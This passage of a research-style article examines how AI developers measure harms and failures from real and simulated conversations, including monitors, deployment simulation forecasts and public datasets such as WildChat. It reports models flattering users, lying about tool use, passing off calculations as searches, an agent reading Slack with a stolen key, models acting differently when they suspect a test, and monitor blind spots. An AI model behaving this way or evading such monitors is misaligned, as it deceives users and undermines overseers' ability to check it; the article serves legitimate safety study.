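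Effects that build up over months are especially easy to miss. Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation separately, so they could not distinguish a person's first request for relationship advice from their two-hundredth. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards have the same weakness because they mostly work on single exchanges. OpenAI says it is a "difficult, long-term challenge" to recognise risks that emerge only over time.

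The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, argues that researchers need to follow anonymised users across many sessions and link their conversations to information such as health or loneliness scores. It cites Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. Over several months he had gone from using ChatGPT for homework to confiding in it, which became public only through his family's lawsuit. The organisation advised the family's lawyers, so it is not neutral, but a study of single conversations could not have found that change.

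Randomised trials can test cause and effect, but they are too small to study rare harms. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, researchers running a trial with 981 participants would expect fewer than one to show signs of psychosis or mania in any given week. It would also be unethical to assign vulnerable people to a chatbot that researchers thought might harm them. Evidence of cause is therefore hardest to get for the most serious harms.

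### Who chooses the questions?

Critics also object that the companies decide what to measure and when to publish it. The Center for Humane Technology says independent experts cannot verify the companies' safety claims, and that researchers who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish unflattering results. The technology newsletter Platformer welcomed OpenAI's mental-health estimates but hoped for updated figures within six months or a year, to show whether changes to the model had made these harms less common.

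OpenAI says its definitions and methods are still changing, so it warned from the start that later figures might not be comparable with earlier ones. It also runs fixed tests of emotional reliance and mental-health conversations on new models, which allow one model to be compared with the next. But OpenAI built these tests from difficult cases and says the error rates do not represent average traffic, so they cannot show whether the number of people affected is going up or down.

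Both companies have published the prompts their classifiers use, so others can apply the same definitions to different data. Anthropic has also let three outside institutions design their own studies of Claude's usage data. The companies have released some unflattering results, including the finding that users prefer conversations that may distort their beliefs.

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to study the trend in rated conversations, which introduces biases. A company could instead track rates over time by running the same classifier on a random sample of conversations every month and storing only the totals. When it improved the classifier, it could run the old and new versions on the same month's sample to show readers how much of any change came from the new method.

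## Can real conversations reveal and predict a model's failures?

After releasing a model, developers also search its conversations with users for failures by the model itself, such as making up facts or claiming to have finished work it never did. Before release, they can have a new model answer messages that people sent to an older one, then count the new model's mistakes.

### Warning signs after release

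The simplest signal is a user's thumbs-down. Developers also read complaints, study how people use a new version, run automated monitors and look for conversations where the user's mood worsens.

Complaints can take a while to reveal a fault. In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating reports that Claude had got worse. It eventually found several causes, including a bug that made Claude forgetful and repetitive, and an instruction in April to be less wordy, which hurt its coding. Each affected different users at different times, so the complaints at first looked like normal variation in user feedback. Neither Anthropic's tests nor its staff's own use of Claude initially reproduced the faults.

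Privacy protections can slow an investigation too. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of an earlier case in which three bugs appeared close together. Anthropic's engineers had limited access to users' conversations, especially unreported ones. The company's tests had missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Automated monitors are faster, but they work best on failures that somebody has already described. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the company's internal coding sessions and rates any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. OpenAI tested it repeatedly on 21 real sessions that deserved a 3, and it rated them 3 or higher 97.6% of the time.

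OpenAI then removed each category of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions to test how it would handle a failure nobody had listed. The monitor still gave 95% of the severe cases at least a 2, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3. Reviewers mainly read sessions rated 3 or 4, so they could have missed most of the severe failures of a new kind. OpenAI said it was developing further checks to find unusual sessions with lower ratings.

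### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

User feedback can also hide a failure. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem with the model. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

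OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. Its standard tests gave generally good results, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though OpenAI had not specifically asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

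Ratings probably helped cause the problem as well as hide it. OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward in training, and it believes this and other changes weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. It then used the same kind of rating in the trial. If people reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them more and also do better in a trial that relies on ratings. Sharma and colleagues later found that Claude's users gave more thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations, which suggests the problem is not unique to ChatGPT.

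OpenAI's explanation was an early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment separating the effects of the different changes. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over bad behaviour even when users seemed to like the model.

### Searching for conversations that went badly

A user may show that something has gone wrong without rating the reply or complaining. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for such cases. A reasoning model searches past conversations for users whose mood got worse. It then judges whether ChatGPT did anything to cause this, quotes its evidence and rates the severity from 0 to 7. Models then cluster these findings to reveal common problems.

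Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain breaches of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one, a user made an ambiguous request for a macro to delete some data from an Excel spreadsheet. ChatGPT didn't ask what the user meant or suggest a backup. It wrote code that deleted entire rows, and the user lost all their data. A grader that saw only ChatGPT's reply might have missed the mistake, which became clear when the user came back to complain.

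In another conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. A third user had just felt an earthquake and asked where it was centred. ChatGPT relied on out-of-date sources, named the wrong earthquake, and stuck to its answer when the user questioned it.

Given only the conversations and no list of failures to look for, the judges found that GPT-5 had more problems with its tone than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements. This matched what users had said publicly. Sheahan also tested the judges on conversations that human experts had rated. As a judge, GPT-5 was better at finding real problems and rating their severity than o3, an older OpenAI model, and o3 was better than the still older o1.

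If conversations in which users' moods worsen are twice as likely as others to contain a breach, it makes sense to read them first, but reading only those can miss most breaches. Suppose they make up 10% of all conversations. For every 90 breaches in the other conversations, there would be 20 in these, or about 18% of the total.

The method is also likely to miss flattery, the kind of failure that OpenAI missed in April 2025, because people who enjoy it may end a conversation happier than they began it. Sheahan says OpenAI does not use sentiment as a training target. Training on sentiment could teach a model to keep people cheerful instead of helping them.

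### How deployment simulation works

A search of past conversations can find a failure only after it has reached users. Deployment simulation is an attempt to find it earlier. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove details that identify people, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The part that remains is called a prefix.
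2. Have the new model write the next reply to each prefix.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for grading each one, and record how often each occurs in the simulated replies. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

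Suppose someone asked the old model to check three websites for the price of a washing machine, and it did. The new model gets the same request, checks only one site, and claims to have checked all three. The user never sees this reply, but it counts as one case of lying about tool use in the forecast.

Williams and colleagues call the new model *X*, the old one *Y* and a category of misbehaviour *c*. Their forecast, *r*_c(*X*→*Y*), is the share of simulated replies in category *c* when *X* answers prefixes from *Y*'s conversations. A perfect forecast would equal *r*_c(*X*), the share in *X*'s real conversations after release.

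To measure how far apart two rates are, the team divides the larger by the smaller:

error = max(*r*₁/*r*₂, *r*₂/*r*₁)

If the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000 replies, the error is a factor of 2 whether the true rate is 20 or 5. Subtracting one rate from the other would make the first error look twice as large as the second. The team adds half a case to every count and one to the number of replies to avoid dividing by zero when a category has no cases.

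Each simulation covers only one reply, so it cannot show how a user would respond to the new model or how the conversation would continue. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments but found no meaningful improvement. Outside researchers can use the same method with public conversations, though less accurately.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 (about 700,000 came from GPT-5.4). The team excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had opted out of training, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic.

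The 20 categories tracked for GPT-5.4 included types of content that OpenAI prohibits, such as harassment, and misleading or unhelpful behaviour, such as inventing search results. The table shows six of the categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of the forecast | Error if assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
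| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5× across the releases. The best result in the table is for lying about tools, where the simulation correctly predicted that the rate would triple.

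Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with an older OpenAI test, which covers only prohibited content and uses difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Among categories whose real rate changed by at least 1.5×, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older test.

Those percentages come from only 13 cases across three releases, of which the simulation got 12 right and the older test seven. Three of the older test's six mistakes were on extremist content, where it found no bad replies from any of the models and so could not predict a change. Without the extremism cases, the simulation got nine out of ten right and the older test seven. With the smaller changes included, the simulation got 20 out of 27 right and the older test 16.

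Judging a forecast only on rates that changed a lot is also a problem, because nobody knows before release which rates those will be. A developer has to decide whether to believe all 20 forecasts. The fairest comparison for that decision is with the assumption that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The simulation did not beat that assumption on the overall score the team had chosen in advance.

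This score measures how improbable each forecast made the observed result. For a forecast rate *p* and *K* cases among *N* replies, it is:

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

Lower scores are better. The simulation scored better than the no-change assumption in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. A few common behaviours strongly affected the average. The simulation's biggest advantage over the no-change assumption was on lying about tools, and its biggest disadvantage was on fabricated facts. Its average would have been better than the assumption's without fabricated facts, but dropping a category after seeing the results would defeat the purpose of choosing the score in advance.

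The simulation did better where rates had changed more. It had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. Developers may therefore find it more useful for warning of large changes than for estimating every rate precisely.

The comparison with the older test is also less certain than it appears. The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026. After the model's release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before any member looked at the real rates. The original forecasts scored better than the older test, but the difference could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.13). For the revised forecasts, the same comparison gave *p* = 0.047 after the team corrected an error that had disadvantaged the older test. Williams and colleagues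 say this does not count as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the results.

OpenAI has since used the method on later models, but it has not always been able to check its forecasts afterward. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, says that OpenAI could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the simulation too much.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release, OpenAI simulated both the new model and GPT-5.5 on the same prefixes. It compared the two simulated rates so that any bias affecting both equally would cancel out. It predicted that prohibited sexual content would rise from about 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It also simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations and compared the results with the real rates. The median error was 1.2× for prohibited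 content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour.

### What went wrong with calculator hacking

Calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 passed off calculations as web searches, is the clearest example of both what the simulation can find and how badly it can fail. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1 and concluded that it would have revealed the behaviour before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one success, achieved in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common. Calculator hacking was also the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied.

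The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. It also got the direction of change wrong, predicting a fall of about 85% from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 when the rate in fact more than tripled.

There are two possible sources of error. Users may have sent GPT-5.4 different messages from those they sent GPT-5.2, or the simulation may not have reproduced the conditions in which GPT-5.4 really ran. To separate the two, the team also simulated GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own conversations. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

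*r*(5.4) / *r*(5.4→5.2) = [*r*(5.4) / *r*(5.4→5.4)] × [*r*(5.4→5.4) / *r*(5.4→5.2)]

The first ratio uses the same model and the same conversations, so any difference comes from the simulation. The second ratio, in which only the conversations differ, accounted for an error of no more than about 2.5× in any category. The simulation must therefore have been wrong by a factor of at least 21 ÷ 2.5, or about eight, for calculator hacking.

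Williams and colleagues suspect that the forecast was wrong mainly because they generated the replies with different software from the live ChatGPT service. They say they have since fixed this mismatch, which would be easier to correct than a change in what people ask. But a developer who had trusted the forecast would have thought the model's problem was nearly gone.

The same error could also have affected the search for new failures. In a simulation of 200,000 replies, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 produces only three or four cases. When the team audited GPT-5.4's real conversations, it assumed it would notice any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times. If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, an audit of the simulation might therefore have missed it. OpenAI found no calculator hacking in its simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but that result is reassuring only if the repair worked.

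### Does the model recognise the simulation?

OpenAI says evaluation awareness has already affected the results of some alignment tests, and it could distort a forecast too. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own behaviour as real use or a test.

| Source of the transcript | Share that GPT-5.2 classified as a test |
|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% |
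| Simulated conversations | 5.1% |
| Traditional tests | 98.9–100% |

GPT-5.2 seems to have recognised the traditional tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved homework or people trying out the model.

The team also measured how often GPT-5.2 brought up being tested without being asked. They searched its chain of thought for statements that it was in an alignment test, and found them in 0.018% of real conversations and 1.2 to 26.8% of transcripts from traditional alignment tests, depending on the type of test. In simulated conversations, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones. This is good evidence that real prefixes make a simulation harder to recognise, at least in ordinary chat.

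### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents are much harder to simulate because a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that each depend on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original session. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would be dangerous because the model could delete the data that the test was meant to protect.

Williams and colleagues instead had another model invent the result of each tool call. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's coding tool. To make the results realistic, they gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. For example, if the new model ran the same command as the old one, it could get the same result.

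A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulation used none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it used all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Later results were slightly worse. GPT-5.6 Sol, as the judge, chose the simulated session as the real one 42% of the time for its own simulation and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra's. Both rates are fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing, but a better model may detect simulations that a weaker one misses. The method also works only for sessions whose files OpenAI can recover.

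For Astra's release in September 2026, OpenAI simulated Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks. Its monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's sessions and 34 of Astra's, a fall of 53%. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

Astra may have behaved better partly because it suspected a test, which makes the fall harder to interpret. Its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI compared only the tasks in which neither model showed signs of this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. That is reassuring, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

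The monitor has a similar weakness because it relies on the chain of thought to judge whether a model misbehaved. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to include incriminating information, so some of the fall in flags could come from this rather than from better behaviour. However, Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, and many severe actions, such as deleting data, are visible without the reasoning.

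The simulation of Sol predicted that it would take severe unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its staff began using Sol. This supports the method, although OpenAI was again checking its own forecast with its own monitor.

### Why very rare failures stay out of reach

OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

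Developers can find more failures with the same number of simulations by concentrating on conversations where a failure is more likely. Suppose a failure occurs once in every ten million conversations, and only in those about chemistry, which make up 0.1% of the total. Its rate among chemistry conversations is one in 10,000, so simulating a million of them would produce about 100 cases. Developers can then multiply the rate they measure by 0.1% to get the rate for all conversations. OpenAI has a tool called LASER that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth testing. But this approach depends on knowing roughly where to look. If the failure also occurred in conversations about cooking, a sample limited to chemistry would miss those cases.

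A failure can also be rare because the model almost always answers a particular message safely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it produced only its most likely reply. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

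To avoid generating so many replies, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal states to make harmful replies more common, then corrected for the change. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that the original model gives reply *x* and *q*(*x*) is the probability that the altered one does, the estimated risk from *k* replies is:

(1/*k*) × Σᵢ *h*(*x*ᵢ) × *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

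*h* is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a safe one. A harmful reply that is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original counts as a thousandth of a case. The method could estimate risks of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies, and it generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling.

Developers could use this method on their own models because they have access to the models' internal states. But it gives the risk for only one message at a time, and small changes in wording sometimes changed that risk by several orders of magnitude. To estimate how often a failure will happen after release, a developer would still need to know which messages people will send.

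*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only a model's replies. It generates artificial prompts, keeps those that produce the worst behaviour and varies them, tracking how rare each stage is. With as few as 200 replies, it could estimate how often a model would produce extremely long answers. This estimate applies only to the artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn that it does not show how common the behaviour is in real use.

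None of these methods can make up for situations missing from the conversations. If a new model is the first that can manage a company's bank account, people will not have asked the old one to do so, and its conversations will contain few chances for that kind of failure. Developers still have to write tests for such failures, or pay people to try to make the model fail.

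## How far can outside researchers get with public conversations?

Outside researchers can also run a deployment simulation if they have real conversations to start from. They can't get these from the companies, but several collections are public. Each collection comes from particular kinds of users, so a model may fail more or less often on it than in ordinary use.

### Free chatbots in exchange for data

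*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of conversations with a free chatbot that the researchers offered on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and demonstrations. The chatbot used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Visitors did not need an account, but they had to agree to the collection of their data and then confirm separately that the researchers could publish it. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. About three quarters of the conversations used GPT-3.5.

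Because of where they hosted the chatbot, Zhao and colleagues think most of its users worked in or around IT, and links on Reddit brought in others. About 22% were in the United States, 16% in Russia and 10% in China. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests some users may have had low incomes, lived in countries where ChatGPT is banned, or wanted to push the model towards explicit or prohibited content.

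The conversations in WildChat support the last of these explanations. At least one of two automated tools flagged 10.5% of users' messages as toxic, and 89% of the messages that OpenAI's tool flagged were sexual. One prompt designed to make ChatGPT write erotica appears 3,903 times, but only 211 users sent it. A random sample can therefore include many conversations from the same few people, whose habits can noticeably change a failure rate.

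*Trust No Bot* (2024) points out that people may have been more inclined to use WildChat for sensitive or forbidden tasks. But the service told users it might publish their text, which gave someone with a confidential contract to summarise a good reason to go elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers and other personal details. Other researchers later found details the software had missed, and WildChat's creators took steps to remove those too.

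A larger version, WildChat-4.8M, continues to July 2025 and includes newer models such as GPT-4o and o1. According to *Worth the Wait* (2026), its public release excludes conversations flagged as toxic. This makes it less useful for studying misuse.

The LMSYS-Chat-1M dataset (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations collected between April and August 2023 from a free website where visitors could talk to one model or send the same question to two models side by side. Visitors consented through the site's terms of use. Most were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to test the latest models. Some groups of prompts were so similar that Zheng and colleagues suspected people had submitted them with scripts.

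About 49% of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, the site's default model, compared with 0.7% for GPT-4 and 0.2% for Claude 2. Researchers can therefore learn little about commercial products from the replies, but they can send the prompts to any model they like. A bigger problem is that people testing a chatbot ask different questions from people who need the answers. Such prompts could also lead a model to identify the conversation as a possible test, as they sometimes did with GPT-5.2.

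### Shared links and donated histories

Chatbot users can create a public link to a conversation, and some of these links end up on the open web. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Internet Archive for links in each service's format, then opened the pages with automated software. They collected 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, dating from April 2023 to October 2025.

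ShareChat has some advantages over the older collections. People were using the actual products and did not know that researchers would read their conversations. The dataset also keeps details such as the sources that Grok and Perplexity cited and the visible reasoning from Claude and Grok. Its conversations average 4.6 exchanges, compared with 2.5 in WildChat and 2.0 in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

People choose which conversations to share, and Yan and colleagues think they favour successful, interesting or unusual ones. The collection therefore probably has too few routine tasks and too few failures. This is a serious bias for safety research, because researchers want to count the failures. The services are also very unevenly represented, with ChatGPT accounting for 72% of the conversations and Claude for 0.7% (946). Claude had the highest rate of toxic messages by one of the two measures, but with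 so few conversations, this may reflect who shared links more than it reflects Claude itself.

The consent is also weaker than WildChat's. Yan and colleagues argue that creating a link shows clear intent to make the conversation public. That is reasonable for a link posted on Reddit, but less convincing when someone sent the link to one colleague and did not expect it to reach an archive, let alone a dataset.

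The same OpenAI moderation tool gives very different results on these collections, as the table shows. The table includes ShareGPT, an older collection of conversations that users chose to share.

| Collection | How people contributed | Conversations | Users' messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Used a free, anonymous chatbot | 1,039,785 | 6.05% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Tried models on a comparison site | 1,000,000 | 3.08% |
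| ShareChat | Created public links | 142,808 | 2.9% |
| ShareGPT | Chose to share conversations | 94,145 | 0.16% |

The rate of toxic user messages in WildChat is almost 40 times the rate in ShareGPT. Small differences between the collections mean little, because the researchers ran the tool at different times and the LMSYS figure comes from a sample of only 1,000. But an estimate of how often people send chatbots toxic messages could range from one in 600 to one in 17, depending on which collection it was based on.

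Data donation, in which users give researchers their own conversation histories, gives researchers more control over who takes part. Researchers at New York University argued for it in *Beyond Red Teaming*, published by Tech Policy Press in 2023. Donors can be asked about their age, beliefs and behaviour, none of which a public link reveals. The main drawback is that people willing to donate may be unusual in ways that no questionnaire measures, so researchers can't correct for those differences statistically.

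Collecting the data is also difficult. A browser extension can record conversations on a computer, but recording them on a phone, especially an iPhone, is nearly impossible. Companies can threaten to sue researchers who build such tools, even when every participant has agreed. The NYU researchers therefore asked AI companies to make it easy for users to donate their conversations. They argued that a simpler process would also produce a better sample, because fewer people would give up halfway.

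The largest such project so far is Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which published its first results in October 2026. A panel of 73,852 people in the United States shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover 3.4 million conversations from the panel's 65,689 adults.

Researchers can measure fairly rare behaviour with a panel this size. Users asked ChatGPT for evidence in 0.22% of conversations about politics. Since about 7.8% of all conversations involved politics, government or law, that would be roughly 600 conversations. In 80% of disputes over a political answer, users mainly asserted a view they already held. This matters for safety because a false answer does less harm if people check it, and these users rarely did so within the conversation, though they may have checked elsewhere.

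The share of conversations that count as health-related also depends on the definition. Health is the main subject of 10% of conversations, but a classifier that checked every conversation for health content, including emotional support, found it in 22%.

Rutgers publishes only totals, without quoting any conversations. This protects the panel's privacy, but other researchers cannot use the conversations to test a new model. They also have to trust the university's classifiers, much as they have to trust OpenAI's, although Rutgers does not sell a chatbot.

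### How well does WildChat predict failures in ChatGPT?

Researchers can look for failures in the replies already in a public dataset. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) does this with 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, after excluding those tagged as adversarial, explicit or impossible to classify. But the replies come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are long out of date. To learn about a current model, researchers have to run a deployment simulation with the old messages.

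There was little reason to expect WildChat to give accurate failure rates. Its conversations are two to three years older than the ChatGPT conversations OpenAI compared them with, and its users had agreed to publication. About two thirds of the conversations in OpenAI's sample had at most two user messages, and in 3% the user sent only a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll tested the idea in June 2026. They took about 100,000 random WildChat conversations and had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to each. The models were o3 and the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5 then graded the replies for 19 kinds of failure, 11 of which were types of prohibited content and eight of which were misaligned behaviour. They compared each model's rate of each failure with the rate in roughly 200,000 or more real ChatGPT conversations with the same model.

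In 95% of cases, the estimate from WildChat was within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. If the WildChat estimate is 10 per 100,000, the real rate is probably between 1 and 110 per 100,000.

That is a wide range, but the failures varied in frequency by a factor of about 10,000, so researchers can still use WildChat to tell a common failure from a very rare one. The average error was also much smaller than a factor of 11, at 3.6 for the eight kinds of misaligned behaviour.

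Williams and colleagues report smaller errors for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 alone. Across all the categories they tracked, estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT conversations. Forecasts based on the old public conversations were therefore worse, but still had some value.

### Can it tell which model is worse?

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the models on each kind of failure, once by their WildChat rates and once by their real rates. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 on average if they are unrelated. For *n* models, where *d*ᵢ is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings, it is:

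1 − 6 Σᵢ *d*ᵢ² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

The average correlation was 0.57 across the 18 categories they could compare. For example, suppose the real ranking of five models, from worst to best, is A, B, C, D, E, and the ranking from WildChat is B, C, A, E, D. The ranks differ by 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the squared differences add up to 8 and the correlation is 1 − 48/120, or 0.6. The WildChat ranking would have seven of the ten pairs of models in the right order, but it would have the worst model in third place.

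Williams and colleagues' results for pairs are similar. For the three models they studied, predictions from WildChat about which of two models would do better were correct 63.9% of the time. This is clearly better than guessing, but an outsider who used WildChat to choose the safer model for a particular purpose would be wrong more than a third of the time.

WildChat can also elicit failures that are specific to one model. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a similar rate on WildChat and in real use, although people wrote the WildChat messages before the behaviour existed. An outsider might have found it by examining the replies, at least with access to the same search tool.

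### What outsiders lose without the reasoning

OpenAI's grader can read a model's chain of thought, which outsiders usually can't. To see how much this matters, Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading with only the tool calls and final replies. The average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 3.6× to 4.0×. In Williams and colleagues' analysis of three models, it rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, a difference that could have been due to chance.

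The loss was larger than average for one category, concealed uncertainty, where the error about tripled without the reasoning. In this failure, a model presents an answer with more confidence than it has, and a confident reply looks the same whether or not the model had doubts. By contrast, a model's promise to keep working after the conversation ends is visible in the reply.

### Why agents are the weak point

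Six of the eight kinds of misaligned behaviour are closely connected to agents' work:

- misrepresenting what work the model has completed
- promising to do tasks in the background
- fabricating facts
- lying about tools
- calculator hacking
- concealing uncertainty

Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. The exact figure should be treated with caution, because the average error for all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, including these six, was only 3.6×. The smallest possible error is 1×, so errors 37 times as large as the rest would average at least 37×. The two figures must therefore come from different calculations.

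Sheahan and Carroll call the larger figure "raw", and a few cases where one rate was close to zero may have inflated it. However, predictions for these six categories were also significantly worse on a second measure that accounts for chance variation in rare events, so the weakness is real, though its size is unclear.

WildChat is probably a worse guide to the behavior of actual agents. The real rates in this test came from ChatGPT, where far fewer conversations involve long tasks with tools than in Codex. Nobody has shown that WildChat can predict anything about an agent that edits files for hours. Its users had no such agent, so their messages contain few situations in which one could make a mistake like deleting the wrong folder.

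Newer public collections do not yet fill this gap. *Worth the Wait* analyses answers from compar:IA, another site for comparing chatbots, some as recent as May 2026. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) does record AI agents, but on Moltbook, a social network where they post, comment and vote. More than a million agents registered within a week of its launch in January 2026. The archive is useful for studying how agents influence one another, but a post does not show what the agent's owner asked it to do or which files the agent changed.

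A dataset of agents at work would need the user's instructions, the tool calls and their results, and ideally a copy of the files. Such data is much harder to publish than a chat, because a single coding session can contain a company's private code and passwords. Sheahan and Carroll call for public datasets with long, tool-using sessions, and they want companies to check these datasets against private data, as OpenAI did with WildChat.

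### What the result permits

Outside researchers can now estimate failure rates in ordinary chat with some idea of the likely error. They can take a random sample of WildChat, get replies from a model through its API, grade them with another model and count the failures. If a company says that a failure occurs once in a million replies and an outsider finds it once in a thousand, the gap would be hard to attribute to the age of WildChat, and the company would need to explain it. But if the company says an update halved the rate, WildChat is too imprecise to confirm or refute that claim.

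An outside researcher's error may also be larger than OpenAI's. Sheahan and Carroll ran the models with the same safety systems they used when measuring ChatGPT, but a researcher using the API may get a different system prompt, tools and filters. Even inside OpenAI, a mismatch of this kind probably made Williams and colleagues' forecast for calculator hacking inaccurate.

OpenAI used the same grader for both sets of conversations, so the comparison can show whether WildChat reproduces the grader's results, but not whether those results are correct. If false alarms were equally common in both sets, the two rates could match closely even for a failure that almost never happened. An outside researcher has to check the grader separately by having people read some of the replies.

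Only OpenAI had the real rates needed to run this test. Outsiders who test Claude or Gemini on WildChat do not know whether their estimates are wrong by a factor of three or thirty. WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI's models, and Williams and colleagues say the dataset may predict those models' behaviour better than that of other models. They encourage other companies to run the same comparison. A company could publish the estimated and real rates for each kind of failure without releasing any conversations.

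The comparison would also need repeating as models and users change. A factor of three in 2026 may be a factor of ten in 2028, when WildChat will be four or five years old. Because the dataset is public, a developer could also train a model on it, perhaps by accident. Zhao and colleagues suggested it as training data and used it to train a chatbot. A model that had learned good answers to WildChat's messages would look safer on them than it is with real users.

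### Comparing models from different companies

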